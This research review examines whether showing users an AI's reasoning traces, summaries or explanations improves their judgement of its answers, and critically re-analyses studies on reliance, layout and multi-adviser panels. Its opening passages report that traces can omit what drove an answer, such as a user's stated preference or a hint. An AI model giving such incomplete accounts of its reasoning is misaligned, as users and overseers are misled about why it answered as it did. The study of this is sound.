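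This suggests that the reversals in a trace can be part of how the model reaches its answer, and that a summary without them may omit the point where the model caught its mistake. It doesn't show that the word "Oh" itself helps, because amplifying the feature also made the model check its steps and backtrack more often. The researchers had also chosen this feature for study, whereas conversational features chosen at random helped only about four percentage points more than other features did.

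### Checking an answer without a faithful trace

A user may not need a faithful trace. *In Search of Verifiability* argues that a reader can check the justification for a single answer even if the model wrote it after reaching the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* also points out that a trace that accurately reflects what the model relied on may still be wrong.

Checking helps less with advice, where a user can check each statement but not how the statements were chosen. For example, a user might ask which of two laptops to buy and mention liking the first. The assistant recommends the first because of that remark, but its trace omits the remark and lists the battery life, weight and price, all accurately. The user could verify every line of the trace without discovering that a preference for the other laptop would have reversed the advice. Mehta's results make this a realistic concern. Of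 seven kinds of hint, models most often followed the one that cited the opinion of a usually correct user. They chose the hinted option in 45.5% of trials, and their reasoning mentioned that hint in only 43.6%.

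## Experiments on showing one assistant's reasoning

Tests of models can show what a reasoning trace leaves out, but only experiments with people can show whether it helps readers. In these experiments, researchers give comparable groups the same kind of advice and vary what appears beside it. In most of them, people who saw reasoning followed the assistant's advice more often. Results differ on whether they also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and some papers draw stronger conclusions than their data support.

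### Agreement when the user knows more

In other cases, the user knows something relevant that the assistant does not. Chen and colleagues created this situation in a hiring task for 752 people. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants used ten past decisions to judge whether the candidate should be hired. They first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

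For the second 20 candidates, participants also saw a rating for "personality fit", which stood for what a manager learns by meeting a candidate in person. The model never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

The extra rating, personality fit, had the largest weight in the formula behind the correct decisions, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. Raising a candidate's fit from 1 to 5 added 6 to the score, twice as much as raising education from 1 to 4. In one example from the study, the model rejected a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience because the employer had turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. A participant who could see that this candidate had a fit of 5 would have had a strong reason to overrule the model.

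One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group saw one line of argument for the recommendation, and a third group saw three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when user and model had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when the user also knew the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing the fit rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

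All three groups overruled the model more often once they had the extra rating, but the groups that saw reasoning did so less often. In the second row, both increases over the group without reasoning are statistically significant (p < .001). Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning makes people rely less on their own knowledge.

The fall in the last row probably overstates this effect. The gain is second-half accuracy minus first-half accuracy, and showing the reasoning also modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the model was more accurate than participants and agreeing with it helped them. Higher first-half accuracy makes the gain smaller even if nobody neglects the fit rating. The agreement figures also combine correct and incorrect recommendations, so it is unclear from them how many of the additional agreements were mistakes.

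The other weakness is that the experiment used rewritten reasoning instead of a raw trace. For the extensive version, the researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning as three reasons supporting the decision. For the brief version, they required the decision to be "clear and unambiguous". These instructions probably removed any doubts that might have made participants more cautious. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the tidy, one-sided reasoning that many products display, but weaker evidence about raw traces.

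### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Palod and colleagues separated the two kinds of acceptance. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about physics, chemistry or mathematics but would mostly be unable to solve problems from the Indian engineering entrance examination. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different display. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each misjudgement.

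| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc explanation, for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Post-hoc explanation, for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

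The table does not support the paper's conclusion about traces. The paper calls traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, and concludes that only the explanation with arguments on both sides made people better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures discernment, was as wide with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation fits the conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it raised acceptance of right ones by far more.

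The paper also states that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone, yet the false trust rate was highest with the answer alone. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues attribute that high rate to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer. But the other groups came from the same population, so Palod and colleagues come close to conceding that the explanations helped.

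The reported results include no significance tests, and the groups are small. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. If all the judgements were independent, a difference between two groups would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 or 14 points. The trace's effect on acceptance of right answers, 14.6 points, just exceeds that margin, while the two-sided explanation's effect on acceptance of wrong answers, 7.3 points, is well below it. The true margins are probably wider because each person made several judgements. The data are consistent with a trace raising acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, and with a two-sided explanation having no effect on it.

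The two-sided explanation is still promising. It presented up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. For the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ), the case against option A listed possible mistakes, including a sign error that would have led to option B. Readers can use such a list to decide what to check, though it doesn't establish whether a mistake occurred. People accepted 57.3% of answers both with this display and with the answer alone, so the display did not simply make them more suspicious. The answers they accepted with it were somewhat more often correct.

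Participants' opinions of the displays were a poor guide to what helped them. They said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, but only 56.5% of the traces, helped them understand how the model reached its answer, even though the model that wrote those explanations had never seen the traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their verdicts were correct. An unconvincing trace may therefore be a useful warning, although people may instead have first decided an answer was wrong and then called its trace unhelpful.

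*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared how people used an AI system's predictions with and without explanations. The explanations changed how often people relied on the system but not how accurate their decisions were overall. People relied on correct predictions more than incorrect ones, and this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction alone. This contrasts with the traces' good results in the table, but the comparison was exploratory, so it is a reason to treat those results cautiously, not to reject them.

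### Contradictions, sources and confident wording

Reasoning can help people reject a wrong answer only if it contains some sign of the error. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for such signs by watching 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. The participants took contradictions as a reason for doubt and looked for sources to check the details.

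The researchers then tested both in an experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta, whose responses came from real products. Theta's answers could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Each participant saw both versions of each feature. The explanations were the supporting details chatbots normally give, not reasoning traces.

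Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

The finding on contradictions is based on few examples. The researchers used contradictions that arose naturally in the responses, and only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained any. Those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way that made people doubtful. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a later experiment with Theta, in which inconsistent explanations made people less confident in their answers but did not reliably change their accuracy. Accuracy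 depended far more on whether Theta was right. Participants answered 67.2% of questions correctly when it was right and 29.2% when it was wrong.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions, each with an assistant's answer and a step-by-step rationale that was either sound or deliberately flawed. Participants adopted 94% of the answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. They also reported more trust in the information when the rationale was sound (4.09 on a five-point scale) than when it was flawed (3.81).

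In cases like the published example, the eight-point drop shows that people noticed the quality of the rationale, not that they made better decisions. The question in the example is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The assistant correctly answers no, and both versions of the rationale end with that answer. The flawed version first places Miami in California, then notes that the city is on the Atlantic. Anyone who rejected the answer because of the California error would have been wrong.

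Some rationales also ended with a sentence expressing confidence or hesitation. People adopted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% after a hesitant one. The 12-point gap between confidence and hesitation is larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed reasoning, even though the sentences were unrelated to the quality of the rationale. Statements of confidence help users only if the assistant expresses more confidence when it is more likely to be right.

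Every group in Sun and colleagues' experiment had access to a rationale, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying one is better than withholding it. They state in their discussion that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing none, but they did not test this. The timing of the display made no significant difference.

### Scores, confidence and workload

People may also use an assistant's reasoning to work on a problem themselves, not just to accept or reject its answer. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems modelled on the American law school admission test. A typical problem asked which of five statements most closely paralleled a remark by Voltaire, "Common sense is not so common." Participants had to consult an AI assistant at least once on each problem and could ask it as many further questions as they liked. The assistant was right on five of the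 ten problems.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimates of their own scores | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| NASA-TLX workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Average session | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

The cleanest comparison is between the answer alone and the summary, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust and made the interaction more enjoyable, but it made a negligible difference to people's scores on the problems. Judging the summary by a satisfaction survey alone would therefore overstate how much it helped.

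Seeing the full trace appears to have lowered participants' scores. Those who saw it solved about 0.7 fewer problems than those who saw only the answer (p < .001). Their average of 5.46 was also close to the 5 they would have scored by always copying the assistant. But their assistant ran on gpt-oss-20b rather than GPT-5, which does not reveal its full traces. The researchers chose problems on which the two models were equally accurate, but the models may still have differed in clarity or in how well they answered further questions.

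This group also had to press a button to see the assistant's answer after the trace. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged independent thought and so reduced any harm. That is plausible, but the model also changed, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the length of the trace alone.

These results also bear on the illusion of understanding, in which people's self-assessment rises more than their performance. Every group overestimated its performance. People who saw only the answer overestimated by 1.74 problems and those who saw the summary by 1.96, a difference well within chance. Those who saw the full trace overestimated by 2.44, significantly more than with the answer alone. This increase came from lower scores, since their estimates were almost identical to those of the answer-only group.

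Seeing the assistant's reasoning also did not help people identify their own mistakes. After each problem, they rated their confidence on a 100-point scale. On average, confidence was only 5 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this gap did not differ significantly between groups.

The workload scores also did not differ significantly (p = .44). This counts against the prediction that a cluttered trace on a hard problem will make the task feel harder, but the test was not sensitive. Participants filled in the questionnaire once, after ten difficult problems, and the difficulty of the logic may have hidden any extra effort from reading. Many may also have read very little of the traces. In their comments, 35.3% of the people with full traces described using the assistant mainly as a source of answers, and about one in ten complained of a burden.

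The experiment does not give a good estimate of how much time displayed reasoning adds. Both groups that saw reasoning took longer, but they also had to answer three additional rating questions after every problem, 30 in all, and could leave comments. Reading time cannot explain the whole pattern, because the group that saw summaries took longer than the group that saw full traces.

### A favourable result

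The most favourable figures come from a small study on a different kind of problem. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how much one member of a network trusts another. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions about an online community, using a diagram of who trusted whom and how much. Each question appeared twice, once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning and once without. The volunteers' accuracy was 28.97% higher and their confidence 24.73% higher with the reasoning.

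The study compared the same volunteers' performance with a model's reasoning and with no AI help, so it doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer with reasoning is better than seeing the answer alone. The researchers removed the model's final answer to make volunteers read carefully, but a reader could probably infer it from many of the explanations. In a separate test on the same community, the models were right about 67% of the time, so following them could have helped volunteers who were new to the subject. Volunteers also saw each question twice, so they could have improved with practice. The paper reports no significance test for the comparison.

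The result is still plausible, because the task was well suited to displayed reasoning. The volunteers had basic mathematical knowledge but had never seen this kind of problem, so the steps could teach them a method. The volunteers could also check each step against the diagram.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how often the assistant is right. In the study by Palod and colleagues, it was right half the time. If the acceptance rates they measured also held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 59 answers in 100 correctly when they saw only the answer, 66 with the two-sided explanation, 71 with the one-sided explanation and 72 with the trace. The one-sided explanation does slightly worse than the two-sided one at 50% accuracy but would do better at 90%, because accepting an answer would usually be the right decision.

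With the one-sided explanation, people would accept about one more wrong answer per 100 than with the two-sided explanation, and nearly six more right ones. That is worthwhile for trivia questions but possibly not for drug doses. The calculation is only a guide, because people who learn that an assistant is usually right will probably accept more of its answers whichever display they see.

The value of agreeing with the model also depends on what the user knows. In the hiring task, the display helped in the first half, when participants had the same information as the model and following it made sense. The same display hindered them in the second half, when they had the additional rating and following the model hurt their decisions.

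Expertise only partly protects against overreliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, on decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. When participants saw only the AI's label, the overreliance rate was 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for the Prolific group. With written reasoning, the rates were 75.0% and 79.7%, and the difference was no longer significant. This suggests that reasoning can reduce an expert's advantage. But when participants saw both reasoning and highlights, tutors were again clearly less prone to overreliance, at 71.8% compared with 83.9%, so the pattern is not consistent.

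On the examination problems, too, a trace may have distracted people who could rely on their own answer and helped those who had none. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve each problem. When they said they did, 80.0% of their verdicts were correct if they then saw the AI's answer alone, and 63.6% if they also saw a trace. When they said they did not, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. However, participants sorted themselves into these groups problem by problem, and those who said they knew how to solve a problem did about as well with a summary (79.2%) as with the answer alone.

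The third difference is whether users can check the reasoning against anything else. In the trust-network study, they could use the diagram. Kim and colleagues added links to outside material to some of Theta's responses. The links reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased it. In the hiring task, participants could check the model's reasoning only against the past decisions. This would not have revealed the fault, because every statement was accurate but a rating was missing. To find it, they had to remember what they knew and ask whether it changed the conclusion.

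This explanation fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which a highlighted route reduced overreliance only when it made checking much easier than solving. But comparing such different tasks cannot isolate the effect of checking. Fernandes and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which people would see reasoning on the same kind of task but could confirm only some of the answers with a calculator or a quick search. If checking is what matters, the reasoning should make people's confidence more accurate only when they can confirm the answer.

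## Experiments on the length and layout of reasoning

If reasoning helps people mainly by letting them check an answer, its form should also matter. In several experiments, every participant saw some reasoning, but its length or layout varied. The forms participants found easiest to follow were often not the ones that best helped them find errors.

### Why raw traces are hard to read

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to look for errors in a raw trace. The users complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Four of them could not connect premises with conclusions, because the model kept returning to earlier steps to revise them.

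Much of a trace's length can come from rechecking. *ReTrace*, by Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), includes a problem about how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. About 65% of the steps in DeepSeek R1's trace for this problem verified or refined the answer.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared raw reasoning traces with three tidier kinds of text. Four groups of 25 people saw the same five questions about overlapping events in a person's life, each with an answer and reasoning. One group saw raw R1 traces, another saw summaries of them in under 100 words, and a third saw post-hoc explanations by a model that had read the traces. The fourth saw short, verifiably correct traces that a program had built by picking out the relevant facts. Participants gave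 all their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Raw traces | Summaries | Post-hoc explanations | Program-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six interpretability ratings | 3.40 | 4.48 | 4.28 | 4.77 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Effort ratings were significantly higher for raw traces than for summaries (2.39), explanations (2.17) or program-built traces (2.86). People found raw traces the hardest to read on every measure, but the size of the difference is doubtful. The paper reports that mental demand did not differ significantly between raw traces and summaries (p = .055) or explanations (p = .21). A gap of nearly 1.8 points on a five-point scale should be easy to detect with 25 people in each group, so the ratings and the test results are inconsistent.

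Longer reasoning need not change how often people agree with the model, as the hiring task showed.

The four kinds of text ranked in almost the reverse order as training material. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) four small language models on each kind. Raw traces produced the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while program-built traces were among the least useful.

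A likely reason is that models and people need different things written down. Restating two dates gives a model another chance to use them, and comparing them in writing shows how to choose between two facts. The program-built trace contains the right fact but doesn't show how to find it. People can look back at the facts and compare them silently, so for them the extra sentences are clutter. The study did not test this explanation, but given its results, developers who select traces for accuracy have little reason to expect those traces to be readable.

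### Finding a planted error

High ratings for clarity don't show that people can find mistakes. Lim and colleagues tested both with six formats, all written by GPT-5:

- plain steps
- a plan followed by a solution
- a series of sub-questions
- a general template applied to the problem
- several chains of reasoning with a majority vote
- a direct answer

They kept only the 27 problems, out of 140, on which every format reached the right answer.

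To plant an error, the researchers changed one step of a correct trace, either making an arithmetic result wrong or introducing a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. They then checked by hand that the trace contained exactly one intended error. They did this for nine problems, producing 42 faulty traces. The factual questions had faulty traces in only two of the formats, because the others did not allow a clean change.

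Fifty students each saw one of these problems in all six formats. Some of the traces contained an error and others were sound. For each trace, students named the faulty step, reported no error or said they could not tell. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI answers.

| Format | Votes for most helpful | Faulty traces flagged | Right step named | Sound traces wrongly flagged |
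|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Sub-questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |

The column for naming the right step includes only participants who pointed to a step. The majority-vote format has more judgements because participants assessed its chains separately.

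In every format, people noticed that something was wrong in at least 92% of faulty traces. This may have been easy because participants could compare a faulty trace with sound solutions to the same problem in other formats. The formats differed much more in how often people found the faulty step. With plain steps, 21 of the 22 people who pointed to a step chose the right one, compared with 12 of 21 when a plan came first. If the judgements were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

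Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions into sub-questions but check better with plain steps. The claim about checking is well supported only for plans. Sub-questions were almost as good as plain steps for locating errors. The evidence against them is that they produced more false alarms, five in 24 sound traces compared with two in 26 for plain steps, and that difference could easily be chance. The preference is also weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the plan received only two more votes than plain steps.

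Still, the most popular format was one of the worst for locating an error. Participants also chose it most often (16 of 50) as the format that made them feel confident when deciding whether to trust the reasoning. None of the 12 participants who found the faulty step in this format classified the error correctly, compared with 10 of the 21 who found it in plain text.

Schröppel (2026) found a similar gap between how people rated a layout and how well they performed with it, in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Eighty people each checked four solutions to arithmetic problems, two of them wrong. One group saw ordinary step-by-step text, and the other saw steps that each stated a goal, premises and a result, with links to the earlier steps they relied on. People rated the structured version significantly higher for ease of use (6.09 against 5.69 out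 of 7) and usefulness (5.83 against 5.43).

Participants did not check solutions better with the structured version. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly with it and 68% with ordinary text. With the structured version, 13 of 37 people correctly recognised at least one mistake, compared with 24 of 43 with ordinary text. Among those who did, feedback to the model fixed 36% of the wrong answers with the structured version and 60% with ordinary text. The differences in judgements and corrections were not significant, so the experiment does not show that structure did harm. The structured solutions were also about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

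### One error in three layouts

An invented example shows how layout can affect what a reader notices. A school is taking 80 people to a museum in coaches that hold 32 people and cost £240 each. It has already raised £450 and wants to know how much more it needs. It needs three coaches, which cost £720, so the right answer is £270. Each version below contains the same deliberate error of rounding 2.5 coaches down to 2.

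In plain steps:

> There are 80 people and each coach holds 32. 80 ÷ 32 = 2.5, so the school needs 2 coaches. They cost 2 × £240 = £480. The school has £450, so it needs £30 more.

As a plan followed by a solution:

> Plan: divide the people among the coaches and round to a whole number. Find the total cost. Subtract the money already raised.
>
> Solution: 80 ÷ 32 = 2.5, which rounds to 2 coaches. 2 × £240 = £480. £480 − £450 = £30.

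As a diagram:

> 80 people → ÷ 32 → 2.5 → round → 2 coaches → × £240 → £480 → − £450 → £30

In the plain version, the word "so" makes the rounding look as if it follows from the division, and a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error. But this version also states in words that the school needs two coaches, and a reader can compare that claim with the question.

A reader can check the solution against the plan and find that every item has been done. A reader who senses a problem could also place it in either the plan or the solution, because the plan includes a rounding step but doesn't specify the direction. This might explain why people in the experiment so often pointed to the wrong step, though nobody has tested it.

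The diagram would make a wrong multiplication or a missing operation easy to spot. But it shows the passengers only as a number in the first box, so a reader could easily forget that 16 of them would have no seat.

### Layouts that helped

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four layouts. The students found the exact faulty step most often with an interactive diagram (85.2% of cases), followed by lines resembling computer code (80.1%), text that appeared one step at a time (79.3%) and ordinary text (66.1%). They were also a few seconds faster with the interactive layouts, but no two layouts differed significantly in time.

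The study's results on finding the exact wrong step are better evidence than its results on judging whether a solution was correct. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so someone who rejected all of them would have judged 90% correctly, more than the diagram group's 85.6%, but could not have located the errors that way. With only one correct solution per person, the study also provides little evidence about false alarms. The paper reports the same test statistic for verdicts, error location and time, so it has probably misreported at least two of the three.

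These results seem to conflict with those of Lim and colleagues, but the two experiments changed different things. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the plan added text and changed the wording of the solution. Zhou and colleagues kept the same steps and rearranged them on the screen. All three of their interactive layouts also summarised the problem's key numbers, matched them by colour and put the problem beside the solution, so a reader could compare a step with the question without scrolling. These shared features may account for most of the benefit, since the three layouts did not differ significantly from one another.

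Structure therefore seems to help when it makes a step easier to compare with the question, and less when it adds text. The result for Schröppel's longer solutions fits this pattern, but a fair test would vary length and the position of the question separately.

Colour can also speed up checking without making it more careful. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link facts in the reasoning to the question. Students took about 47 seconds to check an answer with highlights and 62 without. But *HoT* compares its results to evidence that misleading citations lead people to trust wrong answers. In the coach example, highlights would draw the reader's eye to 80, 32, £240 and £450, which the solution copied correctly, but not to the faulty rounding.

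Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that restyling a justification without adding information did not help raters catch errors. Adding outside information did help, for example by comparing a mathematical solution with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Most of the raters were language models standing in for people, and a model may gain less than a person from having the question close by. In a smaller test, 19 students were 83.6% accurate when they saw only the answer and 80.9% accurate when they also saw a justification.

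### Making long traces navigable

The solutions in the study by Zhou and colleagues had only four to seven steps, while a raw trace can have a hundred. Felder and colleagues tried to make long traces easier to navigate by having a language model divide them into phases and summarise each one. Readers could open a phase to see smaller parts and then the original text. There were two versions, one showing the phases as boxes that filled the screen and the other showing them as a timeline. Eighteen people used both versions and the raw text, with a different problem for each format.

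| | Raw text | Timeline | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of people's summaries of the model's strategy, 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| Judged the answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| NASA-TLX workload (median) | 20.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Preferred this version | 1 | 6 | 11 |

People described the model's strategy somewhat better with either visualisation, and 17 of the 18 participants preferred a visualisation to the raw text. The reduction in workload was significant only for the boxes, and the time people took did not differ measurably. People were no better at judging whether the answer was right, but the problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. The visualisations greatly improved estimates of how much of the trace was spent on verification, which is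 unsurprising because they displayed that figure.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues had software mark suspect steps and draw lines to the conclusions that depended on them. Sixteen people gave the system an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors, although the study had no comparison group. In a technical test, the software found about 80% of the faulty steps, but only about 31% of the steps it marked were faulty. Readers would have to dismiss roughly two false alarms for every real error it marked.

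One participant also could not tell which steps were connected once there were many lines. A diagram that works well for a short arithmetic solution may not suit a long trace.

### Why the workload results differ

Raw traces increased reported workload in the studies by Bhambri and colleagues and Felder and colleagues, but Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference in a much larger experiment. One reason is that Bhambri and colleagues' participants did little except read and rate reasoning, so their workload ratings largely reflected the effort of reading the text. In the larger experiment, the ratings also covered the effort of solving the problems.

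Suppose that solving the problems contributes 40 points to a workload score, reading summaries adds 4 and reading full traces adds 8. The traces take twice as much effort to read, but the score for the whole task rises only from 44 with summaries to 48 with traces. If half the participants skip the reading, the average difference falls to 2 points, which even a large experiment could miss.

Participants could also skim more easily in the larger experiment than in the study by Felder and colleagues, which asked nine questions about each trace, including where the model became confident and which steps were redundant. Participants had to examine the trace to answer those.

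The conflict is smaller for mental demand than for effort or frustration, because Bhambri and colleagues found no significant difference in mental demand between raw traces and summaries. Researchers could test the remaining explanations by recording how much of each trace people read and asking them to rate the workload of reading the trace separately from that of solving the problem. If skimming is responsible, workload should rise with trace length only among people who read most of the text.

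## Experiments on agreement and disagreement among several agents

In most experiments on how users respond to several agents, the agents' agreement or disagreement did not come from a real debate. In some, people read advice from several AI advisers that never communicated. In others, people joined a chat in which the researchers had decided beforehand which agents would object and when. None of the experiments below showed users a system's real internal debate, in which one agent might find a mistake in another's draft, so they provide only indirect evidence about deliberation transcripts.

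### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 people to make 50 yes-or-no predictions each on one of three tasks. In the first, participants read a profile from American census data and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the second, they judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they judged whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered alone, read the advice and answered again. Of the 348 participants, 260 were in the comparison of one, three and five advisers.

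The advisers were decision trees, programs that make a prediction by working through a series of questions about the profile. The researchers used only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%). GPT-4o then wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three features that had influenced it most. Because all the advisers were equally accurate, a panel could be more useful than one adviser only because of how its members' advice combined.

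On the income task, people with three advisers averaged 73.7% correct, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. Both differences were significant, but panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. These results do not show that five advisers are worse than three, because each group had only about 30 people and the gain from five advisers on the dating task narrowly missed significance (p = .064).

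Participants with five advisers also had much more to read, with 250 explanations and the task of ticking the features each one mentioned. Yet on the income task, people rated the AI support about equally confusing with one, three and five advisers (averages of 2.40, 2.41 and 2.43 out of 6), and the ratings did not differ significantly on the other two tasks. Panel size also did not significantly affect how much people felt the AI had reduced the burden of deciding. Tsuchiya and Baba still attribute the lack of benefit from larger panels to confusion, citing the fact that people gained nothing from closely divided panels and that some participants complained about disagreement in their comments.

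### Unanimous and split advice

People responded very differently to a panel of three advisers depending on whether it was unanimous or split two to one. For a split panel, "advice" means the majority's recommendation. On the income task, people who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice in 90% of cases when the panel was unanimous and 46% when it was split. People who started with a correct answer kept it against wrong advice in 21% of cases when the panel was unanimous and 60% when it was split. The table gives these results for all three tasks, but shows how often people gave up a correct answer instead of how often they kept it.

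| | One adviser | Three, unanimous | Three, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: switched to correct advice | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| Income: gave up a correct answer for wrong advice | 51% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending: switched to correct advice | 36% | 54% | 31% |
| Reoffending: gave up a correct answer for wrong advice | 27% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating: switched to correct advice | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| Dating: gave up a correct answer for wrong advice | 44% | 68% | 35% |

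Unanimity made people follow advice more often, whether the advice was right or wrong. On the reoffending and dating tasks, people were at least as likely to abandon a correct answer for unanimous wrong advice as to abandon a wrong answer for unanimous correct advice. The table shows averages of rates that varied widely between people, so small differences in it mean little, but the effect of unanimity is large and appears on every task.

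Following a unanimous panel was still sensible here, because unanimous advice was right more often than participants were. After reading it, people became more accurate on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task, where they were already doing well on the cases that produced unanimous advice. The danger is limited to cases in which every adviser was wrong, where people had little protection.

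On two of the tasks, people switched to the majority's answer less often when one of the five advisers dissented. On the reoffending task, people who disagreed with the majority switched in 67% of cases when all five advisers agreed, 38% when one dissented and 21% when two did. Accuracy rose after four-to-one advice on all three tasks, but did not rise significantly on any task after three-to-two advice. Confidence also fell after three-to-two advice, from 3.79 to 3.17 out of 6 on the income task.

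Confusion is one explanation for the lack of improvement. People did gain from two-to-one splits, which supports this explanation because a three-to-two majority is exactly as reliable as a two-to-one majority if advisers err independently. In both cases the opposing votes cancel, leaving the equivalent of one adviser who is right 70% of the time. But the researchers built all the trees for a task from the same 500 training cases, so the trees probably tended to make the same mistakes. A near-even split may therefore have marked an especially hard case, on which the majority's advice was little help.

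### What agreement is worth

Shared mistakes matter even more when the agents are copies of one language model. Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%. They therefore agree in 37.0% of cases and are right in 34.3 ÷ 37.0 = 93% of those.

Now suppose the three are copies of one model. On half the questions, they all give the same answer because they share the same knowledge or misconception, and that answer is right 70% of the time. On the other half, they err independently.

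- All three are right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 34.3% = 52.2% of cases.
- All three are wrong in 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% = 16.4% of cases.

Each copy is as accurate as before, but a unanimous answer is now right only 76% of the time. A user who assumed that the advisers were independent would expect it to be right about 93% of the time.

| Questions on which the advisers share an answer | How often three agree | Accuracy when three agree | Accuracy when five agree |
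|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 92.7% | 98.6% |
| Half | 68.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| All | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

As the overlap grows, agreement becomes more common and less informative. In the middle row, agreement among five copies is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among three. Five independent answers seldom coincide, so when five copies agree, it is usually because they share an answer to that question.

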